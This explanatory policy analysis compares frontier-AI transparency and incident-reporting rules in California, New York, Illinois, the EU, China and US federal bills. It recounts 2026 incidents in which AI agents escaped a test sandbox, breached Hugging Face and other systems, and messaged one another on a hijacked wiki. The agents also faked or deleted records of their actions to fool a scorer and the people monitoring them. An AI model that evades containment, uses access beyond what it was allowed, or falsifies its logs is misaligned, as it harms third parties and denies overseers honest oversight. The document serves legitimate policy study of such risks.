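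Large developers must also send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the response to earthquakes and wildfires. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, according to *SB53 APCP analysis September 2025* (2025), but late amendments replaced this with confidential summaries.

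It is unclear what the Office will do with the internal-use summaries. The statute requires it to review incident reports and allows it to pass those on to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. For the summaries, the statute only sets rules about who may see them and how to protect them. Officials will presumably read them anyway, but if a company wrote that its new model had learned to evade monitoring, the Office could legally file the summary and do nothing.

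Companies may black out parts of their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. They also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. This exemption seems fair because developers understand their models poorly, but it will make cases hard to prove when a company sincerely trusted weak tests.

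### What New York and Illinois add

Governor Hochul signed the final text of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of its reporting duties repeat California's almost word for word. A small but potentially important difference is that the bill from the New York State Senate (2026) requires a company's framework to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, which gives the state grounds to object to a vague framework.

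New York also gives its regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, more control. A company needs the office's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months. The office may share the summaries with other government bodies and can write rules that require further reports. Large developers must file a disclosure statement on their ownership and contacts every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that California has no equivalent to these requirements. The office can correct a badly designed form within months because it has its own funding and can change what it asks for, whereas California would probably have to amend its statute.

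Illinois wants annual disclosure statements starting in January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format. Researchers could then compare dozens of models without copying figures out of long documents by hand, but only if companies report comparable tests.

Lawyers disagree about when transparency reports become mandatory in Illinois. The National Law Review gives January 2028, but the bill's text before final passage applied that date only to the frameworks and audits. This makes little practical difference, because a company that releases a model across the United States must already publish a report for California.

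Companies are starting to plan for the state laws together. On the day the Illinois House passed its bill, OpenAI released a governance framework designed to meet all three states' requirements, Mondaq reports. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks and lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

### One model from training to release

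Suppose a US company with $800 million in revenue decides on 4 January 2027 to train its first frontier model. Training will take 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, above both the EU and the state thresholds. The company operates in all three states and has signed the EU code. Training starts on 1 February and takes five weeks. On 8 March the company's engineers start using the model internally, and on 1 June the company releases it in the United States and the EU.

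| Date in 2027 | Document | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 18 January | Notice that the model will cross 10²⁵ FLOP | European Commission | The model's place on a list |
| Before 1 February | Disclosure statements | New York and Illinois | In New York, a list of companies that have filed |
| By 1 February | State safety framework | Anyone, on the company's website | Everything except redactions |
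| By 22 February | EU safety framework | AI Office | At most a summary |
| 31 March | Summary of risks from internal use | The three states | Nothing |
| By 1 June | Transparency report | Anyone, on the company's website | Everything except redactions |
| By 1 June | Model Report | AI Office | At most a summary |
| 30 June | Next summary of risks from internal use | The three states | Nothing |

The company can reuse much of the text because the two frameworks cover similar topics. For the EU, it must also publish a summary of the training data and prepare technical documents for businesses that build on the model. It will usually have to send the AI Office an updated Model Report by December, and it must review its state framework within a year.

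The company does not need approval of these filings to release the model. It can submit the Model Report on the morning of 1 June and release the model that day, even if no official has read the report.

Developers may have to report the least during the period when a model is most dangerous. From 8 March to 1 June, the model could be running as an agent inside the company, with access to the company's code and computers. OpenAI's agents were at a similar stage, still in training and testing, when they attacked Hugging Face. The states receive only one summary during those 12 weeks, and it covers only the assessments the company has carried out. If the company tests the model's skill at cyberattacks just before release, the result may not reach any government until June.

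### China and the G7

China's filing system comes closer to licensing. Since 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to assess their security and file the results with the internet regulator before they launch. The regulator publishes lists of the services it has accepted. A technical standard from 2024 specifies how to test a model. Companies need a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those the testers ask. Many of the questions concern politics, so the filings provide little information about loss of control. But China has specified tests and a pass mark in advance, which none of the Western schemes has done.

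The G7 countries chose a voluntary questionnaire, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has run since February 2025. Companies describe how they identify risks, test models and manage security, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round. The questionnaire is useful for comparing policies, but most of its questions are about the company rather than a particular model, and nobody checks the answers.

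### Compliance so far

Companies were often late when reporting was voluntary. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety document on the model about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published a report in August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report and said it was not a frontier model.

California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish their reports by the day of release, and anyone can prove a report was late by comparing two dates. A developer might still excuse a late report by calling the model experimental, as Google did with its early version, because the law doesn't count it as a release when a developer gives others a model mainly to develop or evaluate it. Companies also often keep their training compute secret, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether a model without a report needed one.

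A more difficult dispute arose in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the new law. OpenAI had classed its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable at cyberattacks. The group argued that OpenAI's own framework required extra safeguards against misalignment for such a model, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI answered that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, a reading made possible by wording that it acknowledged was ambiguous. The group could make its case because OpenAI had published both the framework and the model's safety report.

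These documents are often ambiguous. In December 2025 researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, graded 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from other dangerous industries. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. Even a company that copied the best practice in each of the other frameworks would have scored only 52%. The criteria are much stricter than the law, so a low score doesn't mean a company has broken it, but the results suggest that a company can comply with a disclosure law and still be far behind an airline or a chemical plant in managing risk.

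Companies scored an average of 41 out of 100 in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by a Stanford-led group of academics. The average was 58 the year before, and it fell partly because the questions were tougher. The index also covers subjects that the frontier laws do not cover, such as data and labour. Both studies came out before SB 53 took effect, so they provide a baseline for judging the law later. A similar study of the EU's Model Reports is impossible while they remain confidential.

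According to Mondaq, California's Office of Emergency Services had not released its official reporting system by late January 2026, four weeks after SB 53 took effect, and offered companies only contact details.

In their November study of how California is carrying out the law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues treat several basic questions as unsettled, including how detailed a framework should be. They conclude that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and assess companies' claims. They also want the state to prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research, which SB 53 doesn't specifically address. Qualified people are in demand in both industry and government, and contributors to the study have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives the reports.

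### Tests and promises that companies write themselves

Critics object that a company chooses its tests, runs them and summarises the results itself. The company can mislead readers without writing anything false. For example, a model that rarely breaks into a computer system on one attempt may usually succeed within 50, so its success rate depends on how many attempts the testers allow. A determined attacker would try more than once, but SB 53 requires only a summary of the assessment and its results, so a company could publish the rate for a single attempt. The EU's Model Report is more likely to reveal how many attempts were allowed, because the AI Office sees how the company tested the model.

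Supporters reply that publication turns a company's promises into obligations. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn voluntary commitments into public ones that others can monitor and enforce. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey argues that required transparency is the right starting point because detailed rules cannot keep up with the technology. ARI thinks the law is too weak for the whole country, but accepts that it holds developers legally accountable to their own commitments. Since the start of 2026, a large developer that quietly abandons a safety test promised in its framework has risked a state fine as well as the bad publicity it risked before, and an employee who objects can cite the published framework.

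This reply is persuasive for specific promises that a court could apply, such as "We will not release a model until an outside team has tested it for help with biological weapons." But a promise like "We consider external input where appropriate" is very hard to break, and a company's lawyers will prefer it once breaches carry a penalty. A law that enforces only what companies choose to promise may therefore encourage them to promise less.

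SB 53 also lets a company modify its framework and gives it 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The text appears to allow a company to drop a requirement on 2 May, release a model that would have failed it on 5 May, and explain the change on 1 June. Public criticism would come too late to affect the release. Requiring companies to publish changes before relying on them would fix this with little added burden.

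ARI quotes Newsom himself as saying that the law "does a little, not enough". According to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, the law's real test will be the value of the information it produces. By that measure, the most useful improvement would be to have companies report a few tests in the same way, including how many attempts they allowed and what tools the model had. New York's office could consider such a rule from January 2027 under its power to add reporting requirements. The office would have to revise the tests often, because models learn to pass or recognise them, but companies would no longer have sole control over what the public learns.

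## What counts as a reportable incident

An incident report covers something that has already gone wrong, unlike a developer's routine reports, which describe risks it expects. Officials can receive an incident report within days. Incident rules differ mainly in how bad an event must be before anyone has to report it. Under the three US state laws, a developer would usually not have to tell the state if a thief copied a frontier model's weights.

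### The parts of an incident rule

Every incident rule has to define which events it covers and how much harm they must have caused. The OECD distinguishes AI incidents, in which an AI system has led to harm, from AI hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. The Federation of American Scientists published a proposal for a US hub that would collect reports of both.

A rule limited to actual harm produces few reports. Suppose dangerous failures happen ten times a year across the industry and one in 50 does serious harm. The rule would produce one report every five years on average, compared with ten a year if it also covered near misses.

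The remaining parts determine how quickly the information is shared and who can use it. A deadline needs a starting point, such as when a company first suspects an incident or when it is sure. The report must go to someone who can act on it and include enough detail for them to do so. Confidentiality encourages companies to be candid, but other developers then learn nothing unless the recipient passes on a warning.

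### California's four categories

SB 53, the California statute that AGORA reproduces, defines a critical safety incident as any of these events:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
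4. A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first category covers thefts by outsiders and by staff, but only if at least one person is injured as a result. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* notes that late amendments removed both harmless thefts and harmless losses of control from the bill.

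The second depends on the law's definition of catastrophic risk. A single incident must put more than 50 people at risk of death or serious injury, or more than $1 billion of property at risk of damage or loss. It must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A fall in a company's share price is not property damage, according to the California Assembly analysis. If an agent launched a cyberattack on its own and caused $400 million in damage, the developer could reasonably conclude that no catastrophic risk had materialized.

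The same attack would fall under the third category if someone broke a wrist, but not if the only harm was the $400 million loss. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2026) describes this category as including loss of property, but the statute mentions only death and bodily injury. The statute also leaves "loss of control" undefined, although experts disagree about whether the term covers a system that people manage to stop.

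Only the fourth category can produce a warning before anyone is harmed, and each of its conditions narrows it. The model must deceive the developer, so deceiving a customer is not enough. An agent that openly used an unguarded gap in a network might not have deceived anyone. The exception for tests is sensible, because researchers deliberately provoke deception and would otherwise have to report their own experiments. The exception does not cover deception that turns up in an ordinary programming test. The last condition is the hardest to apply, because the law gives no baseline for a "materially increased" risk and the developer makes the first judgement.

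Read literally, the law also has a gap during training. It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If a company uses 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP evenly over five weeks, the model passes that threshold only on about day 23. An incident on day 20 would involve a model that is not yet a frontier model, and California only encourages reports about such models.

The argument for requiring harm before an incident must be reported is fair for loss of control but much weaker for stolen weights. A company can establish that an injury occurred, whereas people can keep disagreeing about whether an event raised a risk. A vague duty could also overwhelm a small office with trivial reports. These concerns apply to loss of control because it has no agreed definition. They apply much less to the theft of a frontier developer's weights, which is a definite and infrequent event.

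### Deadlines and recipients in the three states

A California developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. New York and Illinois use the same four categories of incident but allow only 72 hours. Only California's duty is in force so far. New York's starts on 1 January 2027, when the Illinois act also takes effect, according to MeriTalk.

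Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72-hour reporting period starts upon a determination that an incident has occurred, or when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois uses only the reasonable belief standard, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

Suppose logs on 1 March give a company good reason to believe that its model has been deceiving its monitors, and an investigation confirms this on 22 March. In Illinois, the report would be due by 4 March. The same deadline would apply in New York, unless the company persuaded a court that the "or" in the state's law let it wait for its own determination, which would move the deadline to 25 March. In California, the company would have until 6 April if it treated the confirmation as the discovery.

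All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer must then tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. But the theft of model weights becomes a critical safety incident only after somebody has been hurt, so the 24-hour rule does not cover a theft that is about to cause its first injury.

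The reports can be very short. California and New York ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. In Illinois, developers send similar details to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Developers may amend a report when they learn more, but none of the three statutes expressly requires an analysis of the cause.

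All three states exempt the reports from public records laws. The public can also report incidents, though officials do not have to review those reports. Each state will publish anonymized totals every year, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York. Under the bill the Illinois General Assembly considered, Illinois would follow by January 2029. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials may struggle to describe two or three incidents usefully without revealing which companies had them.

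California and New York can each accept compliance with a federal incident rule that is at least as strict as their own. New York would still require a copy of every federal report, which California's statute does not require.

### Serious incidents in the EU

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these results:

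- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition is much broader than California's. One death is enough, however the model contributed to it, and a system that illegally discriminated against job applicants could qualify without physically hurting anyone. But the harm must actually occur, so an agent that tried to disable a power station and failed would not have caused a serious incident.

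Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents. They must report the relevant information and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. The duty has applied since August 2025. The Act does not specify a number of days, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does for companies that sign its safety chapter:

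| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A suspected link is enough if it is reasonably likely. A power failure needs a faster report than a death because it can spread through the grid while officials wait. The company updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that.

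The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. Later reports add an analysis of the root cause, including any safeguards that failed. They must also include connected patterns the company has noticed, such as data on near misses. Officials can learn far more from these reports than from California's short statement, but they receive the data on near misses only after a serious incident.

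The five-day category is the code's most important addition because it covers thefts of weights even when they hurt no one. The Act's definition does not mention cybersecurity breaches, so a provider that has not signed the chapter, such as Meta, could argue that it has no duty to report a harmless theft.

In November 2025 the European Commission published a template for reports under Article 55. A few weeks earlier it had issued draft guidelines and a different template for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring. PYMNTS quotes the draft guidelines as describing incidents by their "actual or potential negative consequences". But guidelines cannot widen the Act, and Article 3(49) covers only incidents that have led to one of the results it lists.

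Providers of high-risk systems have a separate reporting duty under Article 73. They must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it occurred, generally within 15 days. The deadline is ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of infrastructure or a widespread infringement. If a hiring system built on a frontier model caused a serious incident, the company selling the system might report to a national authority while the model's developer reported to the AI Office.

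The starting date of Article 73 is unclear. The original Act set no separate date for it, so the general date of 2 August 2026 applied. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that July's amendments kept that general date, except for provisions with specific dates. But according to the National Law Review, the amendments postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Most likely, Article 73 has formally applied since August but will have little effect until December 2027, because the rules that classify these systems as high-risk come into force only then.

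### China's cybersecurity rules

China's cybersecurity reporting rules can apply to AI companies. Since November 2025, network operators, a category broad enough to include companies that run AI services, have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents. Most must tell their provincial internet regulator within four hours, while operators of critical infrastructure must report within one hour. An incident is generally reportable if, for example, it exposes the personal data of more than a million people or causes direct losses above 5 million yuan (about $700,000).

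These are by far the shortest deadlines in any of the schemes, but they concern damage to networks, data and services. A model that deceived its developer without causing such damage would probably not trigger them. China's 2023 rules for generative AI also require providers to report illegal content that their services produce.

### US federal law and the Moran bill

CNA reported on 16 September 2026 that no US federal law generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behavior that has not yet caused concrete harm. Older laws require disclosure of particular consequences. A company listed on a US stock exchange must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and all 50 states require companies to tell people when certain personal information leaks. A privately held developer that discovered alarming behavior in testing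 could therefore have nothing to report under either kind of law.

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill in June 2026 that would change this. His office argued in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* that the United States had no clear and formal way to learn when something goes wrong. Moran has called the bill a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", according to CNA.

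Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a developer would have to report a listed event to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that it had occurred. The list includes a model trying to evade oversight, deceive its operators or resist being shut down, as well as theft of model weights and any attempted theft with a credible chance of success. These events would be reportable even if no one was injured. The Secretary would have to set a shorter deadline for imminent or ongoing risks of serious harm, and tell congressional leaders about those cases within 48 hours.

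Developers would also have to report the discovery of certain abilities in a model, even if it had not done any harm. These include a serious ability to help with biological weapons and an ability to automate AI research. This makes incident reports harder to distinguish from routine test reports, but it would close a gap in the state laws by requiring a developer that found such an ability during internal use to report it before release.

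Another clause covers near misses. A developer must report an event if serious harm was reasonably likely and only luck, or something else unrelated to its safeguards, prevented it. If a model gave a user a workable recipe for a pathogen but the user lacked the skill to follow it, the developer would have to report. The clause would not apply if the developer's filter had blocked the recipe. This distinction is a good one because the developer's safeguards prevented harm only in the second case.

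The bill's main weakness is probably the number of reports it could generate. If officials treated every exploited scoring flaw as an attempt to deceive evaluators, a developer running 100,000 tasks a day would have to report about 700 events daily at the 0.7% rate that METR measured for o3. The exception for tests would not exempt these events, because it covers only tests designed to provoke the behavior. The Secretary could solve much of this problem through guidelines, which the bill directs the Commerce Department to keep clear and free of undue burden.

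The bill would bar courts from admitting a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and bar governments from using the information to regulate the company or punish it for the underlying event. Officials could still use the information to prevent a danger to the public, and plaintiffs could sue on evidence obtained elsewhere. These protections may encourage prompt, candid reports, but they could put officials in a difficult position, because an order to stop a danger may also regulate the company that caused it.

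The FRONTIER Act, the House of Representatives bill from Obernolte and Trahan, would keep California's four categories but make theft and loss of control reportable even without death or injury. Developers would have 72 hours to report. New York's original text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), similarly made a theft of weights reportable if it gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm.

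### A theft in which nobody is hurt

Suppose at 9 a.m. on Monday, 1 March 2027, a developer discovers that an outsider has copied the weights of its best model. The thief has not used them, and no personal data was taken. The table below assumes that the developer does business in every place listed and that Congress has passed the two federal bills.

| Rule | Who receives reports | Normal deadline | Must the developer report this theft? |
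|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | AI Office | Without undue delay | Unclear |
| EU code of practice | AI Office | 2 to 15 days | Yes, by 6 March |
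| EU AI Act, Article 73 | National market surveillance authority | 2 to 15 days | No |
| China's cybersecurity rules | Usually the provincial internet regulator | 4 hours for most operators | Probably, by 1 p.m. that day, if the stolen copy was on its network in China |
| US securities rules | Investors, through a public filing | 4 business days | Yes, by 5 March, if it is a listed company and decides on 1 March that the theft is material |
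| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Secretary of Commerce | 7 days | Yes, by 8 March |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Commerce Department official | 72 hours | Yes, by 9 a.m. on 4 March |

Whether the theft is reportable in China is uncertain, because the developer still has its own copy and might claim that its direct loss is small. In the EU, a regulator could try to argue that the theft was serious harm to property, but signatories to the code avoid that dispute.

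Now suppose the thief uses the model in an attack that injures someone on 1 July, and the developer learns of it the same day. A report would be due by 4 July in New York and Illinois. In California it would be due by 16 July, 137 days after the developer discovered the theft.

The result would be different if the model had copied out its own weights by deceiving its monitoring software. California's fourth category could then require a report by 16 March, if the developer accepted that the episode showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law is stricter when a deceptive model takes the weights than when a human thief does, even though the weights are just as exposed in both cases.

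### What aviation and cybersecurity reporting achieved

Aviation shows why near misses are worth reporting. In December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction about when to descend and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system for passing the warning on to TWA.

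The US government created the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send it confidential accounts of mistakes and hazards. NASA runs the system, so reports do not go straight to the aviation regulator, and NASA analysts remove names. The regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. Crimes and accidents do not qualify for this protection.

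Flying has since become far safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated that one airline passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–1977, and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a rate about 39 times lower. Nobody can say how much of this came from reporting, because engines, radar, training and ground-proximity alarms also improved, and reports helped show where such improvements were needed. Still, the TWA crash is strong evidence that a shared warning can matter in a particular case.

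In cybersecurity, the effect of data breach notification laws is smaller but better measured. US states adopted these laws at different times, so researchers could compare states with and without them. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti found in 2011 that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6% on average. Part of that reduction probably depends on victims being able to protect themselves, for instance by freezing their credit, whereas someone who learned that a frontier model's weights had leaked could do very little.

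Cybersecurity treats near misses less consistently than aviation does. The EU's main cybersecurity directive requires reports of significant incidents but makes reports of near misses voluntary. But security researchers routinely report software flaws before anyone has exploited them, and companies publish fixes. This practice is a closer model for AI than breach notification is. However, while a programmer can usually find and repair a faulty line of code, an AI developer may not know why its model deceived a monitor or whether further training has removed the tendency.

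The comparison with aviation fails in other ways. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so a lesson from one flight can protect thousands of later ones, whereas a developer may replace its model within months. Crash investigators can examine the wreckage and flight recorders, but the state offices will mostly see the developer's own account. Aviation regulators know roughly how many flights take off each year. Without similar figures for AI agents, a rise from 10 reports to 20 could mean that the models had become more dangerous, that companies were running twice as many agents, or that companies were reporting incidents more honestly.

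The US state laws copy the least useful part of aviation's reporting system, the duty to notify an authority after somebody has been hurt. The United crew's experience would have helped TWA only if someone had passed it on. California and New York allow the offices that receive incident reports to share them with other parts of government, but neither statute requires anyone to warn other developers, who may have to wait for the anonymized annual report.

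## How the reporting rules handled the incidents of 2026

In 2026 AI agents repeatedly got into other organisations' computer systems. California's SB 53 and the EU's duty to report serious incidents were already in force, but both worked poorly in their first real test. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September brief from the research organisation GovAI, the public learned of the recent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the companies their agents had attacked.

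### The breach of Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. Agents escaped and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems over several days. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model drove most of the activity, and agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had already released, played a smaller part.

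Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents that should have worked alone exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of these agents had received tasks that were impossible to solve because of an oversight. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

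OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and some internet access that the company had not allowed. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and security staff repaired it. But the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or what it meant, and the tests resumed.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's first alert came on 19 July, 54 days after an agent first reached the internet without permission. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on 20 July and told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July. It also notified the EU's AI Office.

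Parts of the first account were later corrected. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) called the main model "pre-release" and wrote that the agents were seeking the test's solutions. A week later it said the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release, and in August the outside investigators concluded that the agents had focused more on the scorer. Developers that report within 72 hours will often get such details wrong, which is a good reason to require a short notice first and a full report later, as under the EU's code of practice.

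### Cases that came to light later

On 4 September researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over DSEwiki, a German site for software developers, and used it to message one another. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts, the first on 24 May, while TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports roughly 18,000. The lower figure is probably safer because SiliconANGLE also describes how the researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history. Accounts of how long the activity lasted range from about one month to two.

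It is still unclear when OpenAI found out about the wiki. Fortune (2026) describes a Reuters story in which unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but its statement did not say when it found out. The company said it had treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident because outsiders were harmed, and the wiki as another example of misalignment, similar to others it had already described. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the statement.

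A week later, independent researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software, in May. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the researchers believed the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. Outsiders cannot settle this because the best evidence is in OpenAI's logs.

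In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the Australian government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The European and Californian rules would not have helped Australia, because they have developers report to officials in Europe and California. Neither requires developers to tell an organisation that their agents have broken into its systems.

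Other companies had similar problems. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three intrusions by its agents. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* lists Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI among the companies that reported misaligned behaviour months after it happened.

| Incident | When the agents acted | When the public or a government learned whose agents they were | Delay |
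|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 10 to 13 July | 21 July | 11 days |
| German wiki | From 24 May | 4 September | About 15 weeks |
| RubyGems | May | 11 September | 15 to 19 weeks |
| Medicare portal | June | September | 9 to 17 weeks |
| Anthropic's three intrusions | Before 30 July | 30 July | Probably months |

The fastest disclosure was OpenAI's, about the breach of Hugging Face, which was the only breach the victim had already announced. OpenAI might have been just as quick without that announcement, but its record on the other cases gives little reason to assume so.

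### California's fourth category

Three of California's four categories of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as an injury, and nobody has suggested that the Hugging Face breach physically hurt anyone or caused close to $1 billion in damage. Only the category for deceptive models could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the elements of that category in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* in July, when little was known about the breach. The August reports make it clearer whether some of those elements were met.

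The model must first have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought this possible but uncertain, because the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Wijk and colleagues found that they had. The agents researched ways to fake, edit or delete records of what they did, and about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained faked passages, all of them minor. A lawyer for the company could argue that the agents were trying to deceive a scoring program, not the people watching for danger. But anyone who relied on the same transcripts to supervise the agents would also have been misled, so this element is probably met.

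The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and this element is probably met as well. OpenAI's test was designed to bring out skill at cyberattacks within a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, nobody had designed it to produce an attack on a real company, and nothing in the August reports suggests that it was meant to tempt agents into falsifying their records.

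The case is much weaker for the last requirement, that the deception demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena point out that better hacking skills make an agent's mistakes more dangerous, but so do most improvements in AI. The breach caused limited financial damage, far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion. However, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that today's models "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". An official who wanted a report could have used those words to argue for one, though OpenAI published them five weeks after the event.

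California officials said the breach fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thought Governor Newsom should have accepted his earlier, broader version.

The officials' reading is defensible, which reflects worse on the law than a mistaken reading would. Arnold and Llerena consider the definition circular, because a company or an official often needs a detailed investigation to decide whether a model deceived anyone or whether a risk has grown, but the report is supposed to supply the information for that investigation. Under their proposal, deception or loss of control would be enough for a report, but so would unexpected behaviour, a security failure, or signs of advanced ability in biology or cyberattacks.

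California would have gained little if the officials had decided otherwise. A report would have been due by 4 August, 15 days after OpenAI linked its agents to the breach, and the law requires only a short statement of what happened. OpenAI's announcement of 21 July already contained more than that. Arnold and Llerena list what a regulator would want to know, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen anything similar before. OpenAI voluntarily answered many of these questions in August.

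The wiki is an easier case, because nobody was hurt and a regulator would struggle to argue that thousands of messages on an abandoned website demonstrated a catastrophic risk. But agents were communicating on the open internet without authorisation weeks before the Hugging Face breach, and other developers would have benefited from hearing about it in June. Representative Moran's bill would be much more likely to cover such a case, because it does not require damage.

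### The EU and models that nobody released

In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the EU's AI Act but that future incidents may not be. The case for reporting the breach is fairly straightforward, because the code of practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. If OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement on 20 July, its first report was due by 25 July.

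The doubt about future incidents arises largely because the reporting duties may not cover unreleased models. TNW reports that the duties in Article 55 apply once a company has placed a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the model that did most of the damage. OpenAI could not have relied entirely on that argument, because agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol had copied some of Hugging Face's private data. The argument will matter much more if the next breach involves only a research model.

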